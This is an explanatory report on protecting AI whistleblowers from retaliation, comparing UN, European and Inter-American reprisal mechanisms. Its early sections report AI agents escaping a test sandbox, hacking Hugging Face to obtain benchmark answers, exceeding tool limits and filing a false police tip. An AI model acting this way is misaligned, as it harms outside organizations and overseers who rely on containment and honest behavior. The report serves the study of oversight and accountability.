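# Protecting people who report dangerous AI behavior from retaliation across jurisdictions

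## Who reports dangerous AI behavior, and what can be done to them?

People who build, test or use AI models sometimes see a model do something that could cause serious harm and report it, and some are punished for doing so. An employer can dismiss them or cancel their shares, a client can end their contract, an AI company can close their account, and a worker whose visa depends on the job can lose the right to stay in the country. Lawyers use the term retaliation for harming someone because they reported, or threatening to harm them so that they won't. Here, a reporter is anyone who passes on information about hazardous model behavior, whether an employee, a contractor, an outside researcher or a user. Hazardous model behavior means anything a model does, or proves able to do, that could lead to serious harm, whether or not anyone has broken a law.

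A few companies hold much of the information the public would need about these AI models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which the state's governor requested, found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. It names protection for whistleblowers (insiders who report) as one remedy, along with outside evaluation and public sharing of information. It is also far from obvious whose law protects a contractor in Kenya who finds a fault in a Californian model that people use in Germany.

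### Two incidents from 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. (An agent is a model that acts on a computer by itself over many steps.) To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It had put the agents in an isolated environment, where they could reach only an internal server for installing software packages. As OpenAI (2026) explained on July 21, the models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their test, a benchmark called ExploitGym, and used stolen credentials and further flaws to run code on its machines. Hugging Face's security staff detected the activity and began containing it before the two companies made contact.

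Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt later counted roughly 1,200 agents on a message board that the agents had improvised, and found that about 700 of them joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

The weeks before the attack matter more for reporting than the attack itself, because there was a hazard to report for about six weeks and the people who had seen signs of it worked at OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on June 27, and responders traced it to agents that were using a message board to move through the network. On-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue. A month before the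 alert, an internal team had watched an agent use the board and other agents reach the internet without permission. In August, after its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported milder incidents on October 9. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that required a fee or an access token, and using link shorteners to get around limits in one of its tools. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

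Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random webpages, and on July 18 the model filled in a Philadelphia police tip form about an unsolved homicide, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description. Anthropic had forbidden it to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

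The tip went to spam, and no detective saw it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), citing the local station 6abc, dates its discovery in Anthropic's logs to September 28. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police on October 7. By those dates, the tip went unnoticed at Anthropic for 72 days, and the company told the police nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

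The break-in compromised a company's servers and the tip hurt nobody, but both are reportable because the test is what the behavior could lead to. A detective who believed the tip might have gone looking for an innocent person. The public learned of both incidents from companies rather than whistleblowers, so they are good evidence of what there is to report but no evidence of what happens to people who report it.

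### Who sees what, and who can lose what

Employees see the most, because they can read the monitoring alerts, the training records and the transcripts (logs of what a model reasoned and did), and they may know what management decided. At OpenAI, they could also find a likely cause of such behavior. Axios reported that in one training run, agents increasingly learned to exploit their surroundings when their proper tools failed, and that some of them earned rewards for it. No customer could have discovered that by using the product. Employees also depend on one company for their salary, often their visa, and equity that can be worth more than years of pay. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong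 promise not to disparage the company.

A company can have access to its records and still miss a serious incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which Claude models got into other organizations' systems. The company found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search did not cover the fourth, from January 2026, which staff found only in August while assembling files for METR. Anthropic then scanned some 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. Someone who notices odd behavior when it happens is therefore useful even at a company that can search all its records later.

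Contractors see only part of a client's work. All four of those incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the test to the real internet. An engineer at such a firm knows how the test works but may know nothing about the client's training runs or its other tests. An engineer who noticed the live connection would have had to tell a paying client about a fault that was possibly their own firm's. The client can let the contract lapse without giving a reason, and the firm can stop giving the engineer work.

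Outside researchers range from government institutes to students with paid subscriptions. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled and published its observations on August 4. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. Most outside researchers have no government backing and see only what a company lets them see. Wijk and colleagues, who were unpaid, had six days in total on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they wrote, though they say it cut nothing important to their conclusions except where they flag it. Such researchers could lose future invitations, early access to unreleased models, or their accounts. A company that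 regards their testing as hacking or a breach of its terms may also sue or call the police. Bommasani and colleagues want a safe harbor for outside evaluators, which is a promise or rule that good-faith testing and reporting will not lead to legal action or loss of access.

Users see the finished product in their own sessions, usually with its safeguards on. People affected by a model's actions, such as the staff of a website it attacks, have a similarly narrow view, although they never signed up to use the model. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but Chan (2026), in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, reported that two of the three companies Claude had hacked did not notice. A user who complains can lose an account and the work stored in it. This is much less serious than losing a career, unless the user is a developer whose whole business runs on the model.

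### Where a report can go

Someone reporting dangerous AI behavior can go to people inside the organization, to a public authority, or to the public. Reporting internally to a manager, a safety team or a hotline is the fastest, since somebody there can stop the model the same day. But it also gives the information, and often the reporter's name, to the party best placed to retaliate. An internal report can also fail without any bad faith, as when the June 27 alert at OpenAI reached the people responsible for responding and they made the wrong decision.

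A public authority, such as a regulator or a prosecutor, can demand documents that a company doesn't want to hand over. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the break-in, and other states' attorneys general asked the company to preserve its records, as Axios reported. They acted weeks after the companies had publicly disclosed the break-in. An authority can't investigate an incident it doesn't know about, and it may have no power over a company abroad.

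Going public through the press, an open letter or an online post brings the most pressure. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage with making OpenAI back down over Kokotajlo's equity. But a public statement can't be taken back, and it may break a confidentiality agreement. It can also spread the hazard if it reveals details of a security flaw. In October, Anthropic left the affected organizations unnamed, at their request and to avoid exposing weak points in their systems, but an individual posting online may not take the same care. Legislators tend to give public disclosure the least protection.

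### Dangerous but not illegal

Many whistleblower statutes protect workers who report violations of the law. This works much better for fraud, which is illegal, than for dangerous AI behavior, which may not be.

A hypothetical OpenAI employee who had seen agents get onto the internet by late May 2026 could have described the danger fairly precisely. But the employee would have struggled to name a law that the company had broken, because the models, the test environment and the rules against going online were all OpenAI's own. By mid-July the agents were inside another company's servers, and the employee could have pointed to laws against unauthorized access, though whether a company commits that offense when its model acts uninstructed is a hard question. A statute that protects only reports of illegal conduct would therefore have protected the employee better in July, after the warning had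 lost most of its value.

Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for a new federal statute, use the same break-in as an example and conclude that it is unclear whether US law would protect an employee who had foreseen it and told a government body. Federal law protects people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public only if they work for the government. Most state laws, with the exception of New York's, cover only reports of legal violations. The 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed an open letter in 2024 had complained about the same gap, because the risks that worried them weren't illegal yet.

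The narrower rule has some merit, because a judge can compare an allegation of illegality with the text of a law. A claim of danger is a forecast, and competent engineers often disagree about forecasts. An employer may also fear that employees will turn every lost argument over a launch date into a protected complaint. Sayidali and colleagues reply that the "substantial and specific" standard has worked in federal law for decades and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. That record shows that judges can apply the standard, but it is weaker evidence of how they would treat a prediction about an unreleased model, which may have no history of accidents.

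### Channels, shields and guarantees

Protections for reporters differ mainly in when they act. A confidential channel, where the recipient may know who the reporter is but must not reveal it, works before the employer has identified the reporter and offers little afterward. An anonymous report hides the reporter's identity even from the recipient, which makes follow-up questions harder. Neither helps much if the content identifies the sender, for example by including details that only someone on call on June 27 would know.

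A legal shield is a court-enforceable rule that forbids retaliation for a report or bars a lawsuit or prosecution over it. It mostly helps after retaliation has happened, when a fired worker sues and a court may award money or the old job. It may also deter some employers from retaliating, to the extent that they expect to lose in court. It applies only to a protected disclosure, meaning a report that meets the law's conditions on what it contains, who receives it and what the reporter believed.

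An institutional guarantee is an organization's standing duty or promise to prevent, watch for and respond to retaliation. It can apply from before the report until years afterwards, so it can cover slow forms of punishment, such as never being promoted, that seldom make a good court case. Its weakness is that it depends on the organization's willingness to carry it out, including when the organization is the reporter's own employer and has to restrain itself.

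The United Nations has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Its human rights bodies rely on lawyers, activists and prisoners' relatives to tell them what governments do, and it calls retaliation against these people reprisal. A witness who speaks in Geneva goes home to the government they accused, while the officials who promised to help stay behind and have no police to send. An AI worker who writes to a distant regulator is in a similar position, because their employer controls their salary, their shares and perhaps their visa. The UN has also recorded cases over many years, including some in which its officials intervened and later noted what happened to the person. The two situations differ in that a government can imprison its critics, whereas a company has to work through contracts and courts and is usually subject to a state that could order it to stop.

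## What happened to people who informed the UN, and did its help work?

In 1990 the UN's Commission on Human Rights told the Secretary-General to report every year on reprisals against people who had given information to UN human rights bodies. Little was known about what happened to these people after the UN stepped in until Janika Spannagel, a researcher at the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, asked a sample of them. *UN Action on Reprisals* (Spannagel, 2021) found that about a quarter of their situations had improved and that more than a third credited the UN with helping, at least at first. A few blamed it for making things worse. People spoke better of the UN's help when it had raised their case more than once. This is the most useful finding for anyone who wants to protect informants elsewhere, but it also needs the most careful interpretation.

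### From an allegation to the annual report

A case starts when someone tells the UN that a person has suffered retaliation for talking to it. The allegation may come from the victim, a relative, or a group such as the International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), a non-governmental organization that supports human rights defenders and sends the UN dozens of cases a year. Many allegations go to independent experts known as Special Procedures, who monitor a subject or a country for the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states. Others go to the committees that oversee human rights treaties, or to staff at the UN's human rights office.

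The experts then write to the government. They send an urgent appeal privately and publish it after 48 hours, and they publish a less urgent letter after 60 days, according to *Ending intimidation and reprisals against those who cooperate with the UN*, a submission Sinclair (2026) wrote for ISHR. Governments had replied in about half of the cases Spannagel studied that had a named victim. Very often they denied the allegation, disputed any link to the UN or called the victim a terrorist or a criminal.

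A committee can also take up a case connected to its own work. The Secretary-General's report for that year (United Nations, 2025) describes an allegation that a prisoner suffered after meeting the UN's torture-prevention subcommittee during a country visit in 2023. The subcommittee contacted the country's ombudsperson and is still following the case. Four committees sent states urgent requests, called interim measures, to protect someone while a case was pending. The president of the Human Rights Council raises allegations with the ambassador of the state concerned. In the year to April 2025, the presidency received allegations about six states, two of which sat on the Council at the time.

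Since 2016, the Assistant Secretary-General for Human Rights has led this work across the UN. The Council had asked for such a post years earlier, but states that opposed the idea had stalled it. The official mostly approaches governments in private. The role isn't supposed to replace the experts or the committees, but Spannagel found that many committees considered their duty done once they had told the official.

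The last step is the Secretary-General's annual report, which covers May to April and appears in September. It lists new cases in one annex and updates on old ones in another, and it names victims only if they agree. The Council then debates the report, and the accused governments can respond. In the first such debate, in 2018, half of the states in the report spoke to deny the allegations, according to Sinclair. Germany was the only state to raise an individual case, that of Ibrahim Metwally Hegazy, an Egyptian lawyer whom the authorities had detained in October 2017. Germany raised his case again a year later.

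None of these steps can force a government to do anything. The UN holds its member states primarily responsible for preventing reprisals, so a request for protection usually goes to the accused government. The process is also slow. If a government confiscated someone's passport in May 2025, the case would first appear in the September 2026 report, sixteen months later, unless an expert had written sooner.

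### The 2026 report

The latest UN report on reprisals, published on September 16, 2026, names 32 states. It omits verified claims about four more because publishing them could have endangered the victims, according to ISHR's *Human Rights Council reprisals debate highlights growing trend of transnational repression* (2026). Eight of the named states sit on the Human Rights Council: Burundi, China, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Egypt, France, India, Pakistan and Viet Nam. The targets included journalists, lawyers, trade unionists and victims of earlier abuses, according to Global Issues' *UN report warns of reprisals against those who collaborate* (2026). More than half of the states had applied, passed or amended laws restricting the ordinary work of civil society groups. Some reprisals took place within the UN, where people harassed participants on its premises or blocked their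 accreditation.

At least 43 people and four organizations, in cases linked to 15 of the 32 states, suffered reprisals outside their home countries. Such cases are part of what the UN calls transnational repression, in which a state targets people abroad, or their relatives at home, to silence them. The methods included surveillance, physical attacks and confiscated passports. States could still reach people who had left partly because their families had stayed.

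In its report for the previous year, the United Nations documented 11 cross-border incidents and attributed them to six states. In nine, people or groups living abroad faced reprisals from actors tied to their country of origin. In the other two, a state targeted people whose only connection to it was that they had told the UN about its conduct. One government kept trying to extradite a human rights defender whom another country had recognized as a refugee. Others refused to renew passports or to let people back in after a trip.

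Cross-border reprisals may well be rising, but the two reports' figures of 11 and 43 can't show by how much. The first figure counts incidents and the second counts people, and one incident can involve several people. The UN has also been paying more attention. Raphaël Viana David of ISHR said the 2025 report reflected a shift within the UN toward recognizing cross-border repression as a form of reprisal, according to ICIJ's *New UN report highlights China's alleged targeting of human rights activists*. A week after the 2026 report, more than 130 UN experts and committee members called for a decisive international response from businesses and the police organization Interpol as well as states (ISHR's *Over 130 human rights experts issue global call* (2026)).

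Many people never talk to the UN because they decide it is too dangerous. In 2025 the UN recorded 62 people in a single state who had declined contact for fear of reprisals. More than 40 people and 14 organizations elsewhere asked it to report their cases anonymously. In 2022, people in a third of the countries in the UN's report had either avoided contact or agreed to speak only anonymously, according to Global Issues' *Human rights* (2022). A government that frightens everyone into silence leaves few reprisals to record, so it can look better than a government whose critics still complain.

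### What the counts measure

The number of states listed in the UN's reports has fallen. The UN listed 45 in 2021 (Global Issues' *Alleged reprisals and intimidation against 240 who cooperated with UN*, 2021), 42 in 2022, and 40 in 2023 (UN Geneva, 2023). It listed 32 in 2025, ten of them members of the Council (ISHR's *HRC60*), and 32 again in 2026. This doesn't necessarily mean that fewer states are retaliating, because the reports depend on who sends in cases and who has time to process them, rather than on a steady survey of the world.

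ISHR is among those who submit reprisal cases to the UN. It submitted 120 cases from 29 countries for the 2025 report, according to its *UN Chief warns of rising transnational repression against human rights defenders*. A year later it submitted 66 cases from 24 countries, according to humanrightsdefenders.blog's *ISHR submits 66 cases of reprisals across 24 States to UN* (2026). ISHR still called reprisals widespread and increasingly sophisticated, and did not take the lower number to mean that they had almost halved.

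Spannagel turned the reports from 2010 to 2020 into a dataset of 709 entries. Of these, 473 concern a named person or organization, 167 concern an unnamed one or a group, and 69 describe general situations, such as a threatening draft law, or advance warnings from the UN. The 2016 report supplied only 30 entries, and the next three supplied 73, 127 and 145. Staffing probably explains the largest jump in the record.

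Until 2016, the staff who supported the Special Procedures compiled the report on top of their regular work. The new senior official came with staff assigned to reprisals, and the number of reported cases rose almost fivefold in three years, during the same period. Spannagel thinks the UN's greater capacity to find cases is a likelier cause than an increase in reprisals. In her data, a growing number of cases also reached the report without earlier action by another UN body, as one would expect if the new team was finding cases that used to be missed. The total dropped to 135 in 2020, when the pandemic canceled many UN meetings and the deadline for submissions fell in its first months.

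ISHR's September 2026 newsletter, *News from HRC63, landmark statement on transnational repression*, reports cuts to the Special Procedures' mandates. If the experts write fewer letters as a result, the recorded total could also fall without any change in how governments behave.

Even in a well-staffed year, some cases are far more likely than others to reach the UN in Geneva. It usually hears about an arrest in a capital city with an active diaspora, but not about a frozen bank account in a remote province. Spannagel compared the reports with an index of how freely civil society can operate and found that the most closed countries hardly appeared. Over eleven years, Azerbaijan and Qatar had no entries and North Korea and Laos had one each, while Bahrain had 64. North Korea's lower count doesn't mean that it is safer to inform on its government than on Bahrain's.

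Politics may also be why some cases are left out. Spannagel writes that ISHR knew of documented cases from Brazil, Russia and the United States that were submitted but never appeared, "presumably for political reasons". In 2025, ISHR complained again that the Secretary-General had left out several of its cases, including some in which relatives at home came under pressure.

Attending or trying to attend a UN meeting abroad preceded 223 of the reprisals in the dataset, while sending in information from a distance preceded 151. These counts don't show that travel is riskier, because reprisals against travelers are easier to detect. Someone who flies to Geneva meets UN staff and activists who will notice if the police are waiting at the airport when that person returns, and a travel ban just before a conference is easy to connect with the conference. Harassment that builds up slowly after a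 written complaint is much harder to trace to it, as a run of poor performance reviews would be for an AI researcher who had reported a concern.

The reports don't count the people who cooperated with the UN and came to no harm, so they can't be used to estimate the risk. A small survey by UN-Women, the UN's agency for gender equality, comes closer. UN-Women wrote to 55 women from civil society who had briefed the Security Council in 2024. Of the 25 who answered, seven had concerns about reprisals over their briefing. That is 28% of those who answered, or about 13% of all 55 if none of the others had concerns. The true share could be higher than either figure if fear kept some women from answering. Briefing the Security Council is also highly visible, so the figures don't apply to someone who sends the UN an email.

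### What became of 68 cases

Of the 406 named cases in the reports from 2010 to 2019, the UN Secretary-General followed up on 156 (38%) in a later report. In 46% of these updates, the situation had worsened or new reprisals had followed, and in only 5% had it improved. In most of the rest, nothing had changed, the news was mixed, or there was no news.

That picture is probably too pessimistic, because people whose trouble has ended have much less reason to write to the UN again than people still in trouble. To correct for this, Spannagel drew 100 of the named cases at random. ISHR tracked down the victims or people close to them and got answers about 68 cases. In 46 of these, the respondent was the victim or belonged to the affected organization. Most of the other respondents, such as victims' lawyers, knew the case very well. Respondents reported improvements in 24% of the 68 cases, while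 the Secretary-General's reports had recorded improvements in 4%.

The survey had separate questions on how the situation had developed and whether the UN's action had helped. The percentages below are shares of the 68 cases. Each group adds up to less than 100% because the remaining people did not know.

| | Short term | Long term |
|---|---|---|
| **How the situation developed** | | |
| Improved | 24% | 24% |
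| Stayed the same | 46% | 37% |
| Got worse | 25% | 29% |
| **What difference the UN's action made** | | |
| Helped | 38% | 32% |
| None | 40% | 32% |
| Harmed | 9% | 13% |

More people thought the UN had helped than saw their situation improve. Only half of those who thought it had helped in the short term also reported a short-term improvement, and for the long term the share was 59%. For each period, there were about 13 of the 68 cases, fewer than one in five, in which the situation improved and the respondent thought the UN had contributed.

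The others weren't necessarily mistaken. Some victims felt less alone, or found that people took them more seriously, even while the police kept harassing them. This kind of help seems to have mattered most to people whom a government had smeared, since a UN report can help repair a reputation even though it can't free a prisoner. Respondents in nine of the 14 defamation cases saw a positive short-term effect, a much higher share than in the whole sample. One person wrote that the government had tried everything to discredit them, but that after the Secretary-General took up the case "people had to take it seriously".

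In some cases the help was more concrete. One organization won a court case brought against it, and the respondent was certain that the UN's interest had swayed the judge. In two other cases the government increased the pressure on the activists but later lifted their travel bans.

Six respondents thought the UN's attention had harmed them in the short term, and nine thought so in the long term. In five cases it helped at first and did damage later. One human rights defender had a brief respite after the UN wrote to the government, but the harassment then returned and grew until the defender fled the country with their family. Another activist found the first international condemnation useful against a smear campaign, but a later UN report set off a new smear campaign. The wider dataset contains 34 cases in which someone suffered a reprisal because the UN had raised an abuse against them.

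Long-term harm from the UN's attention was reported by 26% of women and 8% of men, although women were also somewhat more likely to report a short-term benefit. Spannagel could not tell whether gender or some other difference between the cases explained this. The sample had around 19 women and 37 men, so a few different answers would change the comparison.

Of the 46 respondents who were victims themselves, 19 had not known at the time about at least some of what the UN was doing for them, and four learned of it only from the survey. If an intervention can provoke a government, the person who will bear the consequences should have a say first. Spannagel recommends that UN bodies always tell victims and get their informed consent before acting.

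### Does it help to raise a case again?

Respondents saw a long-term benefit 8% of the time when the UN had raised a case only once, in a single annual report, and 38% of the time when it had raised the case more often, whether in later annual reports or in letters from experts and committees. By contrast, seven of the nine people who reported long-term harm had cases on which the UN had acted only once or twice.

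Spannagel concludes that repeated action matters greatly, and several respondents said much the same. One said the attention was good at first, but the UN had not followed the case closely or given long-term support. A plausible reason repetition helps is that repeated letters show a government it can't just wait for the UN to forget the case.

The numbers are small, however. Given the survey's totals, the 8% must be about one case out of 12 or 13, compared with roughly 21 out of 55 in the larger group. If two more people in the smaller group had answered favorably, its share would have risen to nearly a quarter. Spannagel calls the patterns preliminary and writes that a proper statistical comparison would need several hundred cases.

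Even a larger sample would not show whether UN follow-up helped, because the UN did not choose at random which cases to raise again. Among the seven countries with the most named cases, the follow-up rate was 79% for China and between 11% and 25% for the other six. Spannagel suspects that Chinese activist networks abroad kept supplying the UN with news. Such networks also find lawyers and call journalists, so victims with their support may do better for reasons unrelated to the UN. But the UN also follows up more often on detention and physical attacks, which are hard to undo, and this would make follow-up look less useful than it is.

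The passage of time could also produce this pattern. A case from 2012 had eight years in which the UN could mention it again and in which it could improve. Seven of the surveyed cases came from the 2020 report. When the survey ended in March 2021, there was no later report in which the UN could have followed them up, and "long term" for them meant less than a year.

Respondents saw no difference in the cases that the UN had raised eight or more times. Spannagel suggests that these were prominent cases on which repressive governments rarely back down. She may be right, but if the nature of the cases explains why so much attention failed, it might also explain why moderate attention seemed to work.

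The people who answered may also differ from those who didn't. People in prison or in hiding are hard to survey, and 32 of the 100 sampled cases produced no answer. If none of those 32 had improved, the share of improvements would drop from 24% to 16%. People still in touch with the UN were easier to find and may think better of it. ISHR, which funded the study and contacted the respondents, campaigns for the UN to do more about reprisals. A respondent who had once asked ISHR for help might hesitate to tell it that the help was useless. This is no reason to think that anyone distorted the results, and the study includes plenty that is unflattering to the UN.

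The study is also mostly about governments. Non-state actors alone were responsible for fewer than 6% of the named cases, and only two of the 68 surveyed cases came from liberal democracies. It therefore contains almost no evidence about private employers in places such as California or London. It does give the UN some reason to follow up on cases, since a second letter takes little effort and harm was rarer in this sample where the UN had persisted.

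The UN doesn't follow up on reprisals very consistently. Spannagel calculated how often each UN body had taken public action on reprisals connected with its own work. The Special Procedures had done so in 80% of cases, the treaty committees in 54%, the High Commissioner for Human Rights in 43% and the presidency of the Human Rights Council in 6%.

These rates are not fully comparable. The Special Procedures pass nearly all of their reprisal cases on to the Secretary-General, which raises their rate because any case they have written a letter about is likely to enter the dataset. The presidency's rate excludes anything presidents say to ambassadors in private. Even so, the presidency's 6% is very low, and in 2012 it raised 38% of the cases in that year's report. Presidents may find it awkward to accuse Council members in public, and 29% of the 709 entries concerned states that were members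 at the time.

### Private letters and public names

Private diplomacy lets a government release someone without seeming to give in, and the victim doesn't have to become famous. Critics say a government can ignore a private request without consequences. ISHR has made this argument for years, and much of its criticism concerns the senior official.

Andrew Gilmour, the first to hold the role, spoke publicly about individual cases only a few times, by Sinclair's count. One concerned the head of the Israeli human rights group B'Tselem, who faced attacks and threats after briefing the Security Council. His successor, Ilze Brands Kehris, did not appear to have publicly raised any specific case by April 2026. Claudia Fuentes Julio has since taken over. Sinclair argues that public statements can deter governments and protect victims, and she wants the official to publish a clear policy on handling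 cases. Without one, victims can't easily know what to ask for.

The UN also has serious reasons for discretion. It withheld the claims about four states in 2026 because it feared for the victims, and its staff regularly learn of cases they can't mention for the same reason. A report about an unnamed "participant" gives the victim away if only three people from a small country attended the meeting.

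Some governments object to how the UN reports alleged reprisals. Hungary's mission to the UN in Geneva, in *Interactive dialogue with Ilze Brands Kehris*, called for fair and fully transparent criteria for including cases. Several states raised concerns about the report and its information in the 2021 debate, according to the Geneva Centre (2021). Governments accused of reprisals have an interest in discrediting the list, but they have a point about anonymous cases. When the UN withholds a victim's identity to protect them, the accused state can't investigate or rebut the allegation, so the UN can't expect a detailed answer.

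Sinclair's proposal for the Council's presidency combines private and public pressure. The president would write to the state privately, then publish the letter after 48 hours or 60 days, depending on the urgency, as the experts already do. Victims would have to consent before their letters went into a public register. The government would know it had only a short time to put things right quietly. This seems better than leaving each president to decide whether to speak up, but a fixed deadline could endanger a prisoner whose release is still being negotiated, so the president would need the power to extend it at the victim's request.

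States can also name cases themselves, which spares UN officials the confrontation. ISHR's *UNGA80* (2025) describes a session with Brands Kehris in October 2025 at which Belgium did so on behalf of the Benelux countries. Some governments that make such statements told the UN that they first get the informed consent of the people concerned and then track the statement's results.

Publicity has also failed to protect people. Anexa Alfred Cunningham, a member of the Council's expert body on Indigenous peoples, could not board her flight home to Nicaragua after a session in Geneva in July 2022. The Council's bureau (its president and vice-presidents) named her and Nicaragua in its published minutes and called on the government to clarify the situation. Three years later she still could not go home, according to ISHR. By then, Kadar Abdi Ibrahim of Djibouti had been under a travel ban since he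 took part in a UN review of his country in 2018. The Egyptian lawyer Mohamed El-Baqer had left prison but was on a terrorist list and could not leave the country.

ISHR complained that the Secretary-General had stopped following up on these three while their cases were unresolved. That may be the best outcome a government can get, because the punishment stays in place and the government no longer has to answer for it every September. Spannagel's results give ISHR's complaint some support, within the limits of her sample.

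Spannagel's survey doesn't show that public naming works better than private pressure. Every case in it had already appeared under the victim's name in a public report, so she had no purely private cases for comparison. Respondents were more positive than average when the senior official had taken up their case, but the official had usually done so by writing to the government. Spannagel recommends that the UN keep an internal digital record of every reprisal case, including unpublished ones, and of the private steps it took in each. The UN could then compare the two approaches without exposing anyone.

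## What can regional bodies and development banks add?

The UN can ask a government to stop punishing someone, and can embarrass it if it refuses. Regional human rights courts in Europe and the Americas can order a state to leave a person alone while they consider the case. Development banks, which finance projects in poorer countries, cannot issue such orders, but they can pressure companies that depend on their money. That may make their experience more useful to AI workers, who are more likely to face retaliation from an employer than from a government.

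### Orders that bind a state

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. Under Article 34 of the European Convention on Human Rights, individuals can complain to the Court, and states promise "not to hinder in any way the effective exercise of this right". The Court interprets this promise broadly, to cover threats against applicants, their families and their lawyers, as well as improper contacts meant to talk someone out of a complaint. A state can breach Article 34 even if the complaint fails.

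A ban on hindering people is of little use if the state can do irreversible harm before the judges meet. The European Court of Human Rights can therefore indicate interim measures under Rule 39 of its rules, similar to the urgent requests that UN committees send. The Court does this only when someone faces an imminent risk of irreparable damage, usually death or torture, and most of the measures stop a deportation or extradition. It was unclear for decades whether states had to obey, until *Mamatkulov and Askarov v. Turkey* largely settled the question in 2005.

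In early March 1999, Turkey detained two Uzbeks wanted in Uzbekistan on terrorism charges. On March 18 the Court asked Turkey not to extradite them until its judges could look at the case on March 23. The Turkish government issued an extradition decree the next day. On March 23 the judges extended their request, and four days later Turkey handed the men over. In June an Uzbek court sentenced them to 20 and 11 years in prison, and their lawyers in Strasbourg could no longer reach them.

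Turkey argued that nothing in the Convention gave the Court power to issue binding interim measures. It could cite the Court's own 1991 judgment in *Cruz Varas v. Sweden*, which had found no such power. The judges relied on Article 34, under which states promise not to hinder applications. They reasoned that applicants who have lost contact with their lawyers can't gather evidence, and that the Court can't examine the complaint properly without it. A state that ignores an interim measure therefore hinders the application and breaches Article 34. The judges also noted that the International Court of Justice had declared its own provisional measures binding in 2001. They found against Turkey by 14 votes to three.

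The men gained little from winning. The Court held, also by 14 votes to three, that the evidence did not show a real risk of ill-treatment when they were extradited. The Court acknowledged that Turkey's disobedience had kept it from assessing that risk in the normal way, so Turkey partly benefited from a gap in the evidence that it had helped to create. Almost six years after the extradition, the Court awarded each man €5,000 of the roughly €305,000 he had requested.

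Cabral Barreto, one of the judges in the majority, thought the reasoning went too far. He argued that states had always refused to make interim measures binding, so ignoring one should breach Article 34 only if it prevents the Court from examining the case. *Rule 39 and the Rule of Law*, from the British think tank Policy Exchange, makes a broader historical argument that the states had decided against giving the Court this power. The Court has since moved further from both positions. It held in *Olaechea Cahuas v. Spain* that ignoring a measure breaches Article 34 whatever the judges decide about the rest of the complaint, as *Non-Compliance With a Provisional Measure Automatically Leads To a Violation* (Haeck, Burbano Herrera and Zwaak, 2008) explains. The critics have a fair point about what governments originally agreed to, but a right to complain is worth little if the state can remove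 the person complaining.

States usually comply. In 2005 the Court described failures to comply as very rare. The Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, PACE, has called them relatively rare but expressed grave concern that they were increasing. PACE reports that in December 2013 one of its committees proposed that the Court cautiously explore ordering damages when a state ignores a measure.

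Getting a measure in the first place is much harder. The Court decided 2,701 requests in 2025, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Analysis of statistics 2025* (2026). It granted 222, which was 8% of all requests and 31% of those within the scope of Rule 39. It dismissed 495, and the other 1,984 fell outside the rule's scope. In one week of May 2026, it received 76 requests and granted none, according to the Court's *Interim Measures* (2026). Successful requests can also come from a very narrow group. Strasbourg Observers (2024), a blog about the Court, reported that 91% of those granted in 2023 concerned immigration issues in Belgium.

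An engineer in Berlin who told a regulator about a dangerous model would get little from any of this. Article 34 protects complaints to the Court itself and binds only states, so an employer doesn't breach it by firing someone who wrote to a regulator. A court can make up for lost wages later, which means that a dismissal would hardly ever count as irreparable. Deportation after losing a work visa might count, but probably only if the engineer faced something like torture on arrival. (The Court's rulings on whistleblowers rest on freedom of expression instead.)

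The reasoning in *Mamatkulov* applies to AI whistleblowers better than the rule does. If a company can end a whistleblower's visa sponsorship before anyone has examined the report, the regulator may lose its witness, just as the Court lost contact with its applicants. The regulator could prevent this if it had the power to suspend a dismissal for a few weeks.

### The Americas and Africa

The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights is one of two bodies that issue urgent measures in the Americas. It can ask any member of the Organization of American States to take precautionary measures when someone faces a serious and urgent risk of irreparable harm, even if that person has no case pending. This power comes from the Commission's own rules of procedure, and some governments deny that they have to comply.

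The Inter-American Court of Human Rights can order provisional measures. These orders bind states that have accepted its jurisdiction, because the Court's power comes from a treaty, the American Convention on Human Rights. If a case has not yet reached the Court, the Court can act only when the Inter-American Commission asks it to. The United States has never ratified the convention, so a researcher in San Francisco could at most hope that the Commission would send the US government a request, which the government could decline.

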